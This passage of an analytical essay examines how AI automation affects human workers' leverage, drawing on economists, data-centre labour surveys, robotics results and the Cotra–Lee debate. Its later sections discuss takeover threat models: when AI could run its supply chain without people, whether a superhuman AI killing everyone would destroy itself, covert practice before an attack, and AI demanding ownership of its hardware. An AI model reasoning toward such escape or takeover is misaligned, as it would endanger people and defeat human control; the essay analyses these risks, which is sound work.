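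How the economy reaches this end point also affects workers' leverage. If a shortage of compute delays automation, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually. If limits on AI's abilities delay it, people whose work AI cannot yet do may earn large wage premiums, which disappear when AI learns to do the last of their tasks. Workers might therefore have the most leverage shortly before losing it, so high pay would be a poor guide to how long their leverage would last.

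In *Discussion*, a published comment, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept much of this but doubt that workers would gain. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while today's economy is already partly automated. Further automation could lower wages, especially where machines take over the most expert part of a job. The owners of AI companies might also become powerful enough to pay people less than their work is worth. This possibility is especially important here because Restrepo's model assumes that competitive markets set wages and leaves out political power.

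Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing so fast. Processor performance for a given price improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013, so growth now depends more on spending. Epoch AI finds that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A slowdown would give people more time, but it would have to be severe to change the model's long-run result.

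### Horses, ants and the price of staying alive

A positive wage may still be too low to live on. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) replies to the argument that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. For an AI that could capture all of that light, sparing Earth's share would be like the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to, and that a superintelligence likewise won't spare Earth's sunlight just because it would lose so little.

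Trading for the sunlight would work only if people could use it to produce more of what the AI valued than the AI could, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect this. Comparative advantage applies only if the weaker party continues to exist. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the hay needed to keep them alive. The number of horses in the United States fell by more than three-quarters in about half a century, and people keep most of the remaining ones for enjoyment.

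Smith also takes the comparison with horses seriously, but he thinks hay was the smaller part of the problem, since food was getting cheaper. City land for stables and the human labor of looking after the animals became too expensive. He thinks energy could become too expensive for people in the same way, if AI's owners bid up its price until others couldn't afford fuel or food. He expects governments to prevent this, which is plausible while they answer to voters, but then people would be protected by their votes rather than by their comparative advantage.

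A good reply to the horse comparison is that horses never traded with anyone. Ricardo's theory measures each side's gain against what it would have had alone, so it assumes that both sides own themselves and can decline to trade. A horse could not refuse its owner's terms and work for itself instead. People can own land and sell their labour, and landowners would get richer if AI made land more valuable.

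The reply defends Ricardo's theory but makes it less reassuring. If England had conquered Portugal, the English ruler would still have wanted each country to do the work it was relatively best at, but could have kept all the gains. Comparative advantage helps explain who does which work, while who benefits depends on whether the weaker side can refuse. An AI system strong enough to take people's land or force them to work would not have to let them refuse.

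Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. People who expect AI to ignore us often cite the lack of trade with ants, but Grace thinks ants could do useful work. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria every day for about $5 worth of sugar, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear pipes and look for leaks inside walls. AI systems can talk to us, so the communication obstacle would not arise. Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of removing it.

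Grace is right that being much weaker than someone doesn't make you useless to them. She concedes, though, that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, since ants can reach places we can't. At her prices, a million ants would earn a little more than the cost of their food, which is about $3 a day. If many colonies wanted to work on the same floor, competition would push their pay down towards $3.

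The same thing could happen to people. If AI could do a person's work for $4 a day and staying alive cost $6, that person would still have a comparative advantage in something but would starve without another income. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the general point that we can't infer from comparative advantage how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. Hiring people also has costs beyond wages. If a person's repair saved an AI $4 of compute but explaining and checking it cost $5, the AI would lose $1 even if the person worked for free. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, Newman argues that Smith relies on simplifying assumptions that would not hold in such a world, and costless hiring seems to be one of them.

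### Paying for a person

None of this applies to work that customers value because a human does it. Thompson and colleagues use the example of sport. People watch athletes partly for the struggle, and it is hard to see how any amount of compute could supply that. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AI systems trained on human writing might themselves come to prefer human work for some tasks, but there is little reason to count on it.

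Restrepo doubts that this goes very far. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if you could have a tireless AI equivalent to a team of the world's best, available at any hour. Parents with a sick child would probably not refuse a better diagnosis because it came from an AI. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mostly want to get well, but much less so for a football match or a wedding speech. Therapy may fall in between.

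Demand for services from humans could be large. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on things like entertainment and education. Smith imagines rich people casually paying $300 for a haircut. Salib and Goldstein add that when machines make some goods very cheap, work that still needs people can take up a growing share of spending, as happened when farming and manufacturing became more efficient. If AI made the economy ten times larger and a tenth of all income went to services from humans, spending on those services would equal the whole of today's output, which is well above what all workers together earn now.

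However, someone has to have the $300. People without other income could cut one another's hair, but they would also need to buy food and electricity, and much of that money would go to the owners of AI. People could keep paying for what they buy from machines only if money came back from those owners, through purchases of human services, taxes or dividends. A few thousand very rich customers might not buy enough of these services to support billions of people. Fame would also matter, since a star footballer is harder to replace than most barbers.

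Even well-paid work of this kind would give people rather little leverage over companies or states. A strike by footballers or other performers could win them better pay, because their customers want to watch humans. It would be much less likely to make a government restore a right it had taken away, because the power stations would keep running.

Restrepo suggests that people could live on income from compute instead of wages. A government could tax the owners of compute and pay everyone a basic income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share the income from it. If 95 percent of all income went to the owners of compute, and a public fund owned a fifth of the compute, the fund would receive 19 percent of all income. Giving people their own shares might be safer than an annual payment that a government could cut, although people short of money might sell theirs early.

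Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Millions of people own part of these companies through pension funds and other investments, but most people in the world do not. People could hold a claim on compute without being useful to anyone, so it is a better long-term prospect than a job that AI could do. Courts would still have to enforce the claim, and Smith worries that AI may one day successfully demand to own the machines it runs on.

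## The physical work that keeps AI running, and how many people it takes

People still have to build and repair the machines that AI runs on, whoever owns them. This now gives some workers leverage over AI companies. It could also restrain AI systems with goals of their own, depending on how many people those systems would need and how easily they could replace one person with another.

### From the quartz mine to the data centre

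Making AI chips starts with mining. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made of very pure quartz, most of which comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. A hurricane stopped the mines there for a few weeks in 2024 without causing a chip shortage. Some other mines already use far fewer people. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, though mechanics still have to repair the trucks in person.

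Chip factories look even more automated. Vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers in sealed boxes from one machine to the next, and people rarely touch them. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, employs more than 80,000 people. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work in these factories. People are still there because machines sometimes break, and someone on shift, even at night, has to know how to fix that particular machine.

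Power stations need relatively few people. An American nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800, and a large gas-fired plant a few dozen. Ten large reactors could supply most of the 10 gigawatts or so that the world's AI chips needed in early 2026. They would employ 5,000 to 8,000 people, but would also rely on uranium miners, line workers and spare-parts factories.

These head counts are a crude measure of automation, because they don't separate the people who repair machines from those who design or sell chips. Nobody seems to have published the detailed map of the stack that Cotra wants.

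At one data centre in Singapore, a team of 20 keeps the power and cooling running around the clock, according to The Straits Times' *Data centre ‘building doctor’* (2026). Keith Fong, one of its four team leads, often walks more than 10,000 steps a day across six floors, checking for hot spots or a burning smell. Much of the equipment he checks can run for a while without human help. Batteries and generators take over if the grid fails, and sensors detect smoke long before a person could, so people mainly handle problems the designers did not expect.

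A much larger data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, has up to 120 people on site, about 50 of them staff, according to Wallstreetcn's *年薪6.6万美元起，我在数据中心当“AI保姆”*. The lead engineer, James Waddy, walks 30,000 steps a day and checks the rooftop equipment for bird damage. The article also describes Jeff Hansen, a technician at another company who joins glass fibres with cores less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide. A machine lines up the cores and fuses them, which no one could do by hand. Hansen lays and tests each fibre, and if the test fails, he has to work out why. One room can contain thousands of these joins.

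Data centre operators are more willing to let AI advise them than to let it act. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 71 percent would trust a properly trained AI system to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. Only 31 percent would let it adjust settings such as cooling within fixed limits, and 16 percent would let it reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment. These answers measure trust, not the AI's ability, so they could change quickly if a few operators had good results.

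### What the shortage is worth

In the same survey, 53 percent of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. The share of operators short of electrical skills rose from 25 percent in 2023 to 38 percent. The survey covers data centres of every kind, most of which were not built for AI.

Employers are paying more as a result. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that US job postings mentioning data centres had more than doubled in two years, while postings overall fell by about 12 percent. About a quarter of the data centre postings were for installation and maintenance workers. Hourly workers in these jobs could expect about $10 an hour more in a data centre than elsewhere, a 42 percent premium, which implies roughly $34 instead of $24. Some of the premium probably pays for night shifts or additional skills, but a shortage of workers is the obvious explanation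 for much of it.

Kelly Services, a staffing company, expected US data centres to employ 650,000 people by 2026, 30 percent more than in 2023, and to create more than 180,000 construction jobs, CFO Dive reports. Kelly also says that rivals hire away a quarter of data-centre staff. Kelly earns money by finding workers, so it has an interest in describing a shortage as severe, but the Uptime survey similarly found that 28 percent of operators were losing staff to competitors.

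Randstad, another staffing company, puts the average time to hire a skilled worker at 56 days, against 54 for a tech worker, according to Construction Dive. Fifty-six days is a long time for a data centre to go without the people who keep it cool. In the earlier example, technicians who would take 60 days to replace could push their pay far above its long-run limit. A whole crew that walked out of a real data centre might be in a similar position.

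For now, technicians compete for work mainly with other people. Searches for data-centre work on Indeed were eight times higher in 2026 than in early 2022, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Kelly advises employers to recruit from telecoms and the electricity grid. Waddy, who has a business degree and used to sell heating and air-conditioning systems, started on the night shift and worked his way up. If enough people make similar moves, the pay premium could shrink even if robots take over none of the work.

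The people who build data centres can slow AI's growth, but only the people who run data centres and power stations could stop AI within days. A shortage of electricians, plumbers and air-conditioning technicians has delayed US data-centre projects and raised their cost, according to ThinkSet's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). But if every construction worker stopped tomorrow, existing data centres would keep running.

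AI companies can also pass the shortage on to others by paying more. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that data-centre projects are raising wages in the skilled trades, worsening shortages elsewhere and making homes more expensive to build. So far the workers have gained mostly money, and there is little sign of electricians demanding a say in how AI companies use the data centres.

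Automation may also create new work. A Randstad analysis of job postings found that demand for robotics technicians has risen 107 percent since late 2022, compared with 18 percent for electricians (Fortune, 2026). A data centre that replaced its technicians with robots would still need people to repair the robots, but probably fewer people than before.

Employers have reasons besides wages to want fewer people. Among operators who had suffered a damaging outage, 89 percent told Donnellan and colleagues that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Forty percent of operators count a reduction in human error as a benefit of using AI, down from 51 percent the year before.

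### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's three thresholds measure how much a whole sector would lose if everyone in it stopped work. She explains them in Planned Obsolescence with the example of farming. If nobody could do any farm work, ploughs, seed drills and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100 percent, as it would have in the year 1000. If farmers lost their machines instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other more productive.

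A sector reaches adequacy when its machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow it down more than removing all the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. The first row of the table is Cotra's example, and the other figures are only illustrations.

| Sector | Output lost without people | Output lost without machines | Highest threshold reached |
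|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 100% | well over 90% | none |
| Machines barely manage alone | 95% | 90% | adequacy |
| Machines matter more than people | 60% | 95% | parity |
| People get in the way | −5% | 99% | supremacy |

A sector can therefore rely almost completely on machines and still be far from able to run without people. It also isn't obvious when a sector reaches adequacy. Cotra points out that nobody would hand AI research over to machines that could barely do it. Similarly, a power station's owner won't send everyone home just to see whether the machines can run it alone, so the first real test might be a long strike.

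Under supremacy, people would cost more in food and supervision than their work was worth, like the human partner of a chess computer. Machines could beat people at every task without reaching that point, because a slower worker can still be useful. Betty, the slow accountant in the earlier example, still made Alice richer.

People could still have considerable leverage over companies after parity. In the third row of the table, the sector's output would fall by 60 percent if everyone refused to work, which is more than most employers could withstand. But the thresholds show what would happen if everyone stopped at the same time, and most disputes involve one crew at one site.

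### Why the robots have to be in place

Cotra counts AI systems as self-sufficient only if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died. According to Planned Obsolescence, they would need the whole industry that makes and powers their chips, along with robots to build and maintain it. At first, they would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. Eventually they would need more hardware to make more copies, so they would also have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find new materials when old ones ran out and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

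Adequacy in making chips would not be enough if old chips wore out faster than machines alone could replace them. There is quite a lot of room for inefficiency, though. Suppose chips last six years and the world's stock of AI compute triples every year, as it did in 2025. One year's production then makes up two-thirds of the stock, but keeping the stock at a constant size would take only about one-sixth of it a year:

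production needed ÷ current production = (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

AI could therefore maintain its numbers even if removing people cut chip production by 75 percent, as long as the power supply and everything else kept working.

Cotra's milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might be capable of running robots that build and maintain power stations, but people might still be doing that work themselves. If everyone then died, the system might not be able to build the robots before the grid failed, in which case it would not have been self-sufficient, despite having the skills.

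She regards this as an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to put capable robots to work quickly, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who thinks capable robots would sit unused for decades disagrees with her about what will happen, whereas an argument about whether some system counts as "general intelligence" can easily be only about what the term means.

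A robot that can do the technicians' job weakens their long-run bargaining position as soon as it goes on sale, but they keep their short-run leverage until the company has installed it.

### An AI that killed everyone

The essay from AI Impacts points out that if a superhuman AI killed everyone on Earth today, at once and without warning, as some people fear one could, it would probably destroy itself too, because it would lose the chip makers scattered across the world and the people who run the grid. Other organisations have found it hard to copy what the chip makers' engineers know, much of which isn't written down.

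The chips would be the less urgent problem. On the same assumptions as before, about one-ninth of the stock would fail within four years without new chips, and a third within five. Almost all the rest would fail during the sixth year. Operators currently replace servers after about 41 months, according to Donnellan and colleagues, but they do so partly because newer servers perform better, so the old ones could often keep working. An AI that had somehow secured its electricity would have several years to learn to make chips.

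AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligent AI might work out how to do everything itself, but if it killed everyone first, it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robot hands as good as ours would help but would not be enough, because most people already have capable hands and still need years to learn a trade.

Lee's example of the chip factories, where the machines and textbooks remain but the workers vanish, supports this. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on what those workers know, because automating their jobs is profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her second argument is plausible for a machine that the system could do without, but less convincing for the power grid, where a bad enough mistake might shut down the system before it could learn anything.

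An AI could also practise before attacking, though people would probably notice it making chips. AI Impacts warns that people might ask an AI to show that it could reproduce itself, and calls that an obviously dangerous request. But an AI may not need to practise in secret or wait to be asked. If more companies build AI-driven factories, as Samsung plans to, AI systems will learn to run the supply chain openly, at their owners' expense and without raising suspicion.

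The AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that the fear of a sudden massacre usually assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue. Without such goals, it would have less reason to seize power. AI Impacts acknowledges that this is not a complete answer, because some humans kill others and then themselves.

This is a good argument against sudden extinction in the near future, at least if the AI understands how much it depends on people, but it isn't a reason to think that people would keep any influence. An AI that needed ten million workers would have to keep them alive, along with whoever fed and looked after them, but it would not have to let them vote or keep the other eight billion people alive.

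### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra's guess that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people is hard to check, but most of those people must work outside data centres. The United States has about 2,700 operating data centres, according to Wallstreetcn. If each employed 50 people, like the one in Ashburn, the total would be 135,000. Kelly's much broader figure of 650,000 is also far below tens of millions.

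It isn't clear which workers the count should include. A chip factory needs chemicals, the chemical plant needs lorries, and the lorry driver needs food and a doctor. When the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, asked how anyone could separate the AI stack from the rest of the economy, Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would probably take over work across the whole economy. Until then, a count would be too low if it left out the farmers who feed the technicians.

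Cotra thinks that millions of robots might one day do nearly all the physical work, with only thousands of people doing the rest, as in a highly automated factory where someone still moves parts from one machine to another. Lee disagrees because the tasks left for people are scattered. People have to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential and its robots can do only 99 percent of the job, a person has to be at that mine for the other 1 percent. He doesn't know whether the work would take millions of people or hundreds of millions, but he is confident that it would take more than thousands.

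The number of workers needed depends heavily on where the work is. Suppose the AI stack had 100,000 sites that occasionally needed a person to do physical work. Keeping one person at each site around the clock would take four people per site, each working 42 hours a week, or 400,000 in all, even if each had only ten minutes of work a day. If one person on duty could cover ten nearby sites, 40,000 people would be enough.

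The answer therefore depends partly on how long a broken machine can go unrepaired. Digital Realty, which runs the Ashburn data centre, wants to raise its data centres' uptime from 99.999 to 99.9999 percent. That would cut downtime from about five minutes a year to about 30 seconds, and it requires having people close by. An AI system whose only goal was to survive could tolerate far worse service, such as a server staying broken for a month while someone travelled to it. This makes Cotra's lower numbers more plausible for an AI with its own goals, while companies with paying customers would need more people.

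Lee also says that if an AI civilisation needed only a thousand people for physical work, it could use robots that broke down once a week and keep repairing or replacing them. Robots that unreliable would be impractical for tens of millions of jobs but manageable for a thousand. The fewer people an AI needs, the worse their substitutes can be, so the last workers might lose their place well before robots could match them.

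### Anyone with an earpiece

The workers' skills matter as well as their number. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that relied on unskilled people wearing head cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He expected this to require tens of millions of people, and he hoped they wouldn't tolerate it.

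Part of this arrangement already exists. The team in Singapore offers a service called "remote hands", in which an engineer such as Fong checks and troubleshoots equipment for a customer who may be in another country. Fong has a degree in mechanical engineering and can often diagnose problems himself. If an AI system supplied the knowledge, the person on site might need little more than the ability to see and handle the equipment.

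The AI, or the company running it, would still depend completely on human labour, but each worker would be very easy to replace. In the earlier example, a crew that took 60 days to replace could threaten losses of 6,000. If the company could have untrained replacements working the next day, the crew could threaten losses of only 100. The workers' pay would also fall towards whatever an untrained person would accept, however expensive robots were.

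Refusing this work collectively would be extremely difficult. The world has about five billion working-age people, so an AI system that needed ten million workers would run short only if more than 99.8 percent of those people refused. Physical threats would make refusal even harder, but with so many people to choose from, ordinary wages might attract enough workers.

Distance would restore some of this leverage to the workers. An unemployed person in Lagos cannot replace a miner in Chile by tomorrow morning, so people near an important and isolated site could still cause trouble by refusing to work. Some jobs are also hard to do by following instructions through an earpiece. An AI system can tell a beginner exactly where to put each foot on a telephone pole, but the beginner may be afraid of heights, and a mistake with a high-voltage cable can kill.

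Earpieces also work only if the AI system already knows what to do. An engineer in Taiwan would keep some leverage for as long as they alone knew how to stop a particular machine from malfunctioning. But a head-mounted camera would record what the engineer looked at, what went wrong and which adjustment fixed it. Those recordings could help train a replacement, either a beginner with an earpiece or a robot.

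## How fast robots could replace the people

To take over a technician's job, a robot needs software that can work out what to do, and hands and sensors good enough to do it. It also has to last long enough to cost less than the technician, and manufacturers have to build enough of these robots. Robots have improved at very different speeds in these four respects, so one impressive machine is weak evidence of when robots could replace technicians. The timing matters for technicians' leverage over their employers, and it determines how long an AI system with its own goals would need to keep people alive.

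### Software for unfamiliar tasks

Many robot-control models learn by imitation. A person steers a robot arm through a task many times, and the model learns to reproduce the movements. These specialist models often fail when conditions change. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), one of them moved a carrot from a conveyor belt to a plate in 24 of 25 trials under familiar conditions, but in only 8 of 25 under unfamiliar ones. Further training by trial and error raised its successes under unfamiliar conditions to 17 of 25. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a change in camera angle or starting position usually reduces performance more than a change in lighting.

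In November, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple reported much better results without any demonstrations (*On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, 2026). They gave a general-purpose AI model control of a robot arm. The model uses camera images to write code that moves the arm, checks the result and decides what to do next. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on twelve tabletop tasks, while two leading specialist models succeeded in 49 and 30. When the gripper couldn't pick up a book lying flat, the model pushed it to the edge of the table and grasped it there. The comparison somewhat favoured the general model, because it could clear an error in the arm's controller and continue, while the same error ended a specialist's trial.

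The choice of general model made a large difference. On 120 simulated tasks, the success rate was 35 percent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 83 percent with Opus 5.5. Robots may therefore get better because AI companies are improving their models for other reasons. This supports Cotra's view that bad brains hold humanoid robots back more than bad bodies do. But the software that connects the model to the arm also matters. When tested on a quarter of the same tasks, an earlier system that used Opus 5.5 scored only 25 percent.

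Results outside the laboratory are less encouraging. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,699 head-to-head comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. General AI models did about as well as specialists, but none of the systems could reliably finish the varied tasks. Unitree's G1, a walking humanoid, did worst. Its specialist models trained on 100 demonstrations of each of its five tasks but never completed one. On average, they got between 13 and 23 percent of the way through.

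Even a success rate as high as Apple's may be too low for unsupervised work. If a repair required twenty such tasks in a row, and each failed independently 3.7 percent of the time, the robot would complete the repair less than half the time (0.963²⁰ ≈ 0.47), and someone would have to deal with the failures.

The general models are also slow. Apple's system took 280 seconds on average to complete a task, and the arm stood still for 211 of them while the model reasoned. In *MESA* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on a simulated two-armed robot, the model's delays were typically 13 times as long as the robot's working time. Bagherieh and colleagues accept that this delay makes their system impractical for now, but note that the cost of a given level of AI capability has been falling roughly tenfold a year. A slow robot could still be useful for swapping cables overnight.

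### Hands and touch

In August, a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Sprinting speed is weak evidence of whether a robot could replace a technician. In his debate with Cotra, Lee argued that running and dancing are easier for robots than picking something up without crushing it, which takes exactly the right amount of force.

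The roboticist Rodney Brooks has given a reason why this might stay difficult. According to the moderator of Cotra and Lee's debate, he argues that robots have no good data from which to learn touch, because we don't yet have sensors that can record the signals a human hand relies on. A video of a technician pushing in a connector, for example, doesn't show how hard she pushed. If Brooks is right, the head-camera recordings that might train a technician's replacement would lack important information about touch.

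One reply is that a robot hand doesn't have to work like a human one. The cameras on self-driving cars are worse than human eyes in some ways, but the cars compensate with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot hand could similarly combine pressure and infrared sensors.

Apple's experiment provides some evidence for each side. The arm had only cameras and a simple two-fingered gripper, yet it succeeded at nearly all the real-world tasks, so a good model can do a lot with a poor gripper. In the simulated tests, however, the best model failed 173 times out of 1,200, and in 77 of those cases the gripper couldn't handle the object's shape or weight. The benchmark wrongly rejected another 44 results, which leaves 52 other failures. So the gripper was already a bigger obstacle than the model's own mistakes. The objects were also fairly easy to handle, and none was as delicate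 as the glass fibres that data-centre technicians join.

Cotra wonders whether robot hands are still bad because nobody knows how to make a good one, or because someone could do it for $100 million but has had no reason to spend the money. If the obstacle is money, AI companies could remove it quickly. Lee also accepts that people could redesign machines for clumsy robots, for instance by fitting the machines with bigger knobs. Data-centre companies are well placed to do this because they control their buildings and buy equipment in bulk.

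### What a robot costs to keep working

AgiBot, a Chinese company that ships more humanoids than anyone else, had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that time, so its revenue was about $31,000 per humanoid. The average price was probably lower, because the revenue presumably includes other products and services.

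Suppose a company buys a robot at that price, runs it for 4,000 hours a year, and finds that it works a third as fast as a technician who earns $34 an hour. The robot has to last long enough to do $31,000 worth of the technician's work:

31,000 × 3 ÷ 34 ≈ 2,700 hours, or about eight months

This leaves out repairs, electricity and supervision. Supervision could easily outweigh everything else, because a robot that needs a technician to watch it saves nothing. Still, the purchase price no longer looks like the main problem. It matters more whether the robot can do the job and how long it works before it breaks.

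There is much less public evidence about breakdowns than about sales. In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint Research expects companies that lease out humanoids to set up maintenance platforms, which could make the robots cheaper to own. Lee doubts that today's robots are nearly as durable as the human body, which can work for decades and heal a cut finger. A robot that must return to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out is unlikely to pay for itself, however well it moves.

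Lee bases this partly on robots he has written about. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed a technical breakthrough. He suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of work, that people still had to maintain them, and that the profit on each delivery was small.

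### Meta's robot technicians

The most direct evidence about robots that could replace people in the AI stack comes from Meta's data centres. WIRED first reported the story on 28 August 2026, after interviewing current and former Meta workers, and all later accounts rely on its reporting. The table combines details from TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), tbreak and Techstrong IT.

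| Task | Machine | How far along |
|---|---|---|
| Moving server racks and tracking inventory | Self-driving tug and wheeled scanner | In use at several sites |
| Inspecting failed equipment | The inventory scanner | On trial; cannot tell red lights from green |
| Swapping network cables | Two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics in Altoona, Iowa | On trial since June 2025; slower than technicians |
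| Switching servers off and on | Robotic arm from Kinova | On trial |
| Reseating components | Wheeled robots with arms from ABB in New Albany, Ohio | On trial |
| Cabling Nvidia GB300 systems | None | Meta has concluded that robots can't do it yet |

People still supervise the robots, open doors for them, guide them between buildings and check the indicator lights. Some of the work that robots can't yet do is on the machines that AI runs on, such as the GB300. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry had seen many pilots and demonstrations "but no provable working solution".

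A Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually take over up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. The system doesn't work yet, and Meta has not confirmed the estimate. Other outlets changed the figure's meaning when they repeated it. Wilkins applied it to the Kinova arm, which Meta is testing for a different job, and Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026) wrote that such tasks make up 80 percent of many workers' days.

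Wages alone give Meta little reason to automate its data centres. Hyperion, its $50 billion site in Louisiana, should provide 1,000 permanent jobs, according to Information Age. Even at $100,000 per job, the annual payroll would be only 0.2 percent of the cost of the site. The workers could have considerable leverage if they all refused to work, because a shutdown would hurt Meta far more than doubling their pay would. That leverage might be a better reason to automate than their wages. The shortage of technicians is another reason, since robots would let Meta build more data centres without finding as many people.

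For now, Meta says it needs more skilled workers, and it has started to train thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing work. It has not announced a timetable for using the robots more widely. But the tests may already be affecting its staff. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026) quotes a complaint that the company no longer wants people who can think independently. If Meta divides the work into steps simple enough for a robot, an untrained person could probably do it too, so technicians could lose leverage before robots replace them.

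Other companies are working on the same tasks. Microsoft has tested a pair of robot arms, one of which moves cables aside while the other plugs a network component into the port behind them.

### How many robots, and what they do

Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. Companies shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), so the forecast looks achievable.

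Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a rival estimate of 19,100 for the same half-year and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that a third research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000. All of these sources report that shipments are growing very fast.

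Few of these robots do work that keeps AI running. More than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, research or collecting data to train other robots. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, about 4,000 robots in total. Shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. However, the factories that build entertainment robots could later build robots for work that AI depends on, such as chipmaking.

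### From 50,000 robots to ten million

Suppose annual production starts at 50,000 in 2026 and doubles at a steady rate. The time it takes to reach a target is:

years = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 50,000)

With annual doubling, production reaches 10 million in a little under eight years and 100 million in eleven.

| Production doubles every | Years to 1 million a year | Years to 10 million a year | Years to 100 million a year |
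|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.3 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| 14 months | 5.0 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| 2 years | 8.6 | 15.3 | 21.9 |
| 3 years | 13.0 | 22.9 | 32.9 |

The 14-month row is close to what analysts expect. IDC (2026) forecasts over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a similar forecast of 500,000. Omdia thinks production could pass a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Market research firms' forecasts tend to be optimistic, but production has recently been growing faster than in any row of the table.

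The time robots would take to replace people depends more on the doubling time than on the number of people to be replaced. With annual doubling, replacing 100 million people instead of 10 million would take only 3.3 years longer. Increasing the doubling time from one year to three would delay the replacement of the first 10 million by 15 years. Because exponential growth reaches large numbers quickly, AI's dependence on tens of millions of people may not protect them for long.

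A robot also needn't be as fast as a person to replace one. A robot that worked a third as fast for three times as many hours would do the same amount of work. If it worked those hours but were only a tenth as fast, replacing each person would take about three robots, and if the number of robots doubled every year, building enough of them would take another 1.7 years.

Breakdowns affect the cost more than the date. If every robot lasted exactly a year, the number working would equal the past year's production, so the dates in the table would also be when the working fleet reached the same size. If production doubled every year, robots that never wore out would make those dates only a year earlier, since most robots would be recently built anyway. Robots that lasted a week would make them about five years later.

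Keeping a fleet of ten million robots running would take 520 million replacements a year if each robot lasted a week. At $31,000 each, these would cost about $16 trillion, roughly half the annual output of the United States. If each robot lasted ten years, the fleet would need only a million replacements a year, at a cost of $31 billion. So Lee is right that durability is crucial if robots have to replace millions of people. But replacing only 1,000 people with robots that lasted a week would cost about $1.6 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of what Meta expects to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

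The calculation assumes that the robots can do the work. If they can't, it shows only how quickly the number of robots could grow.

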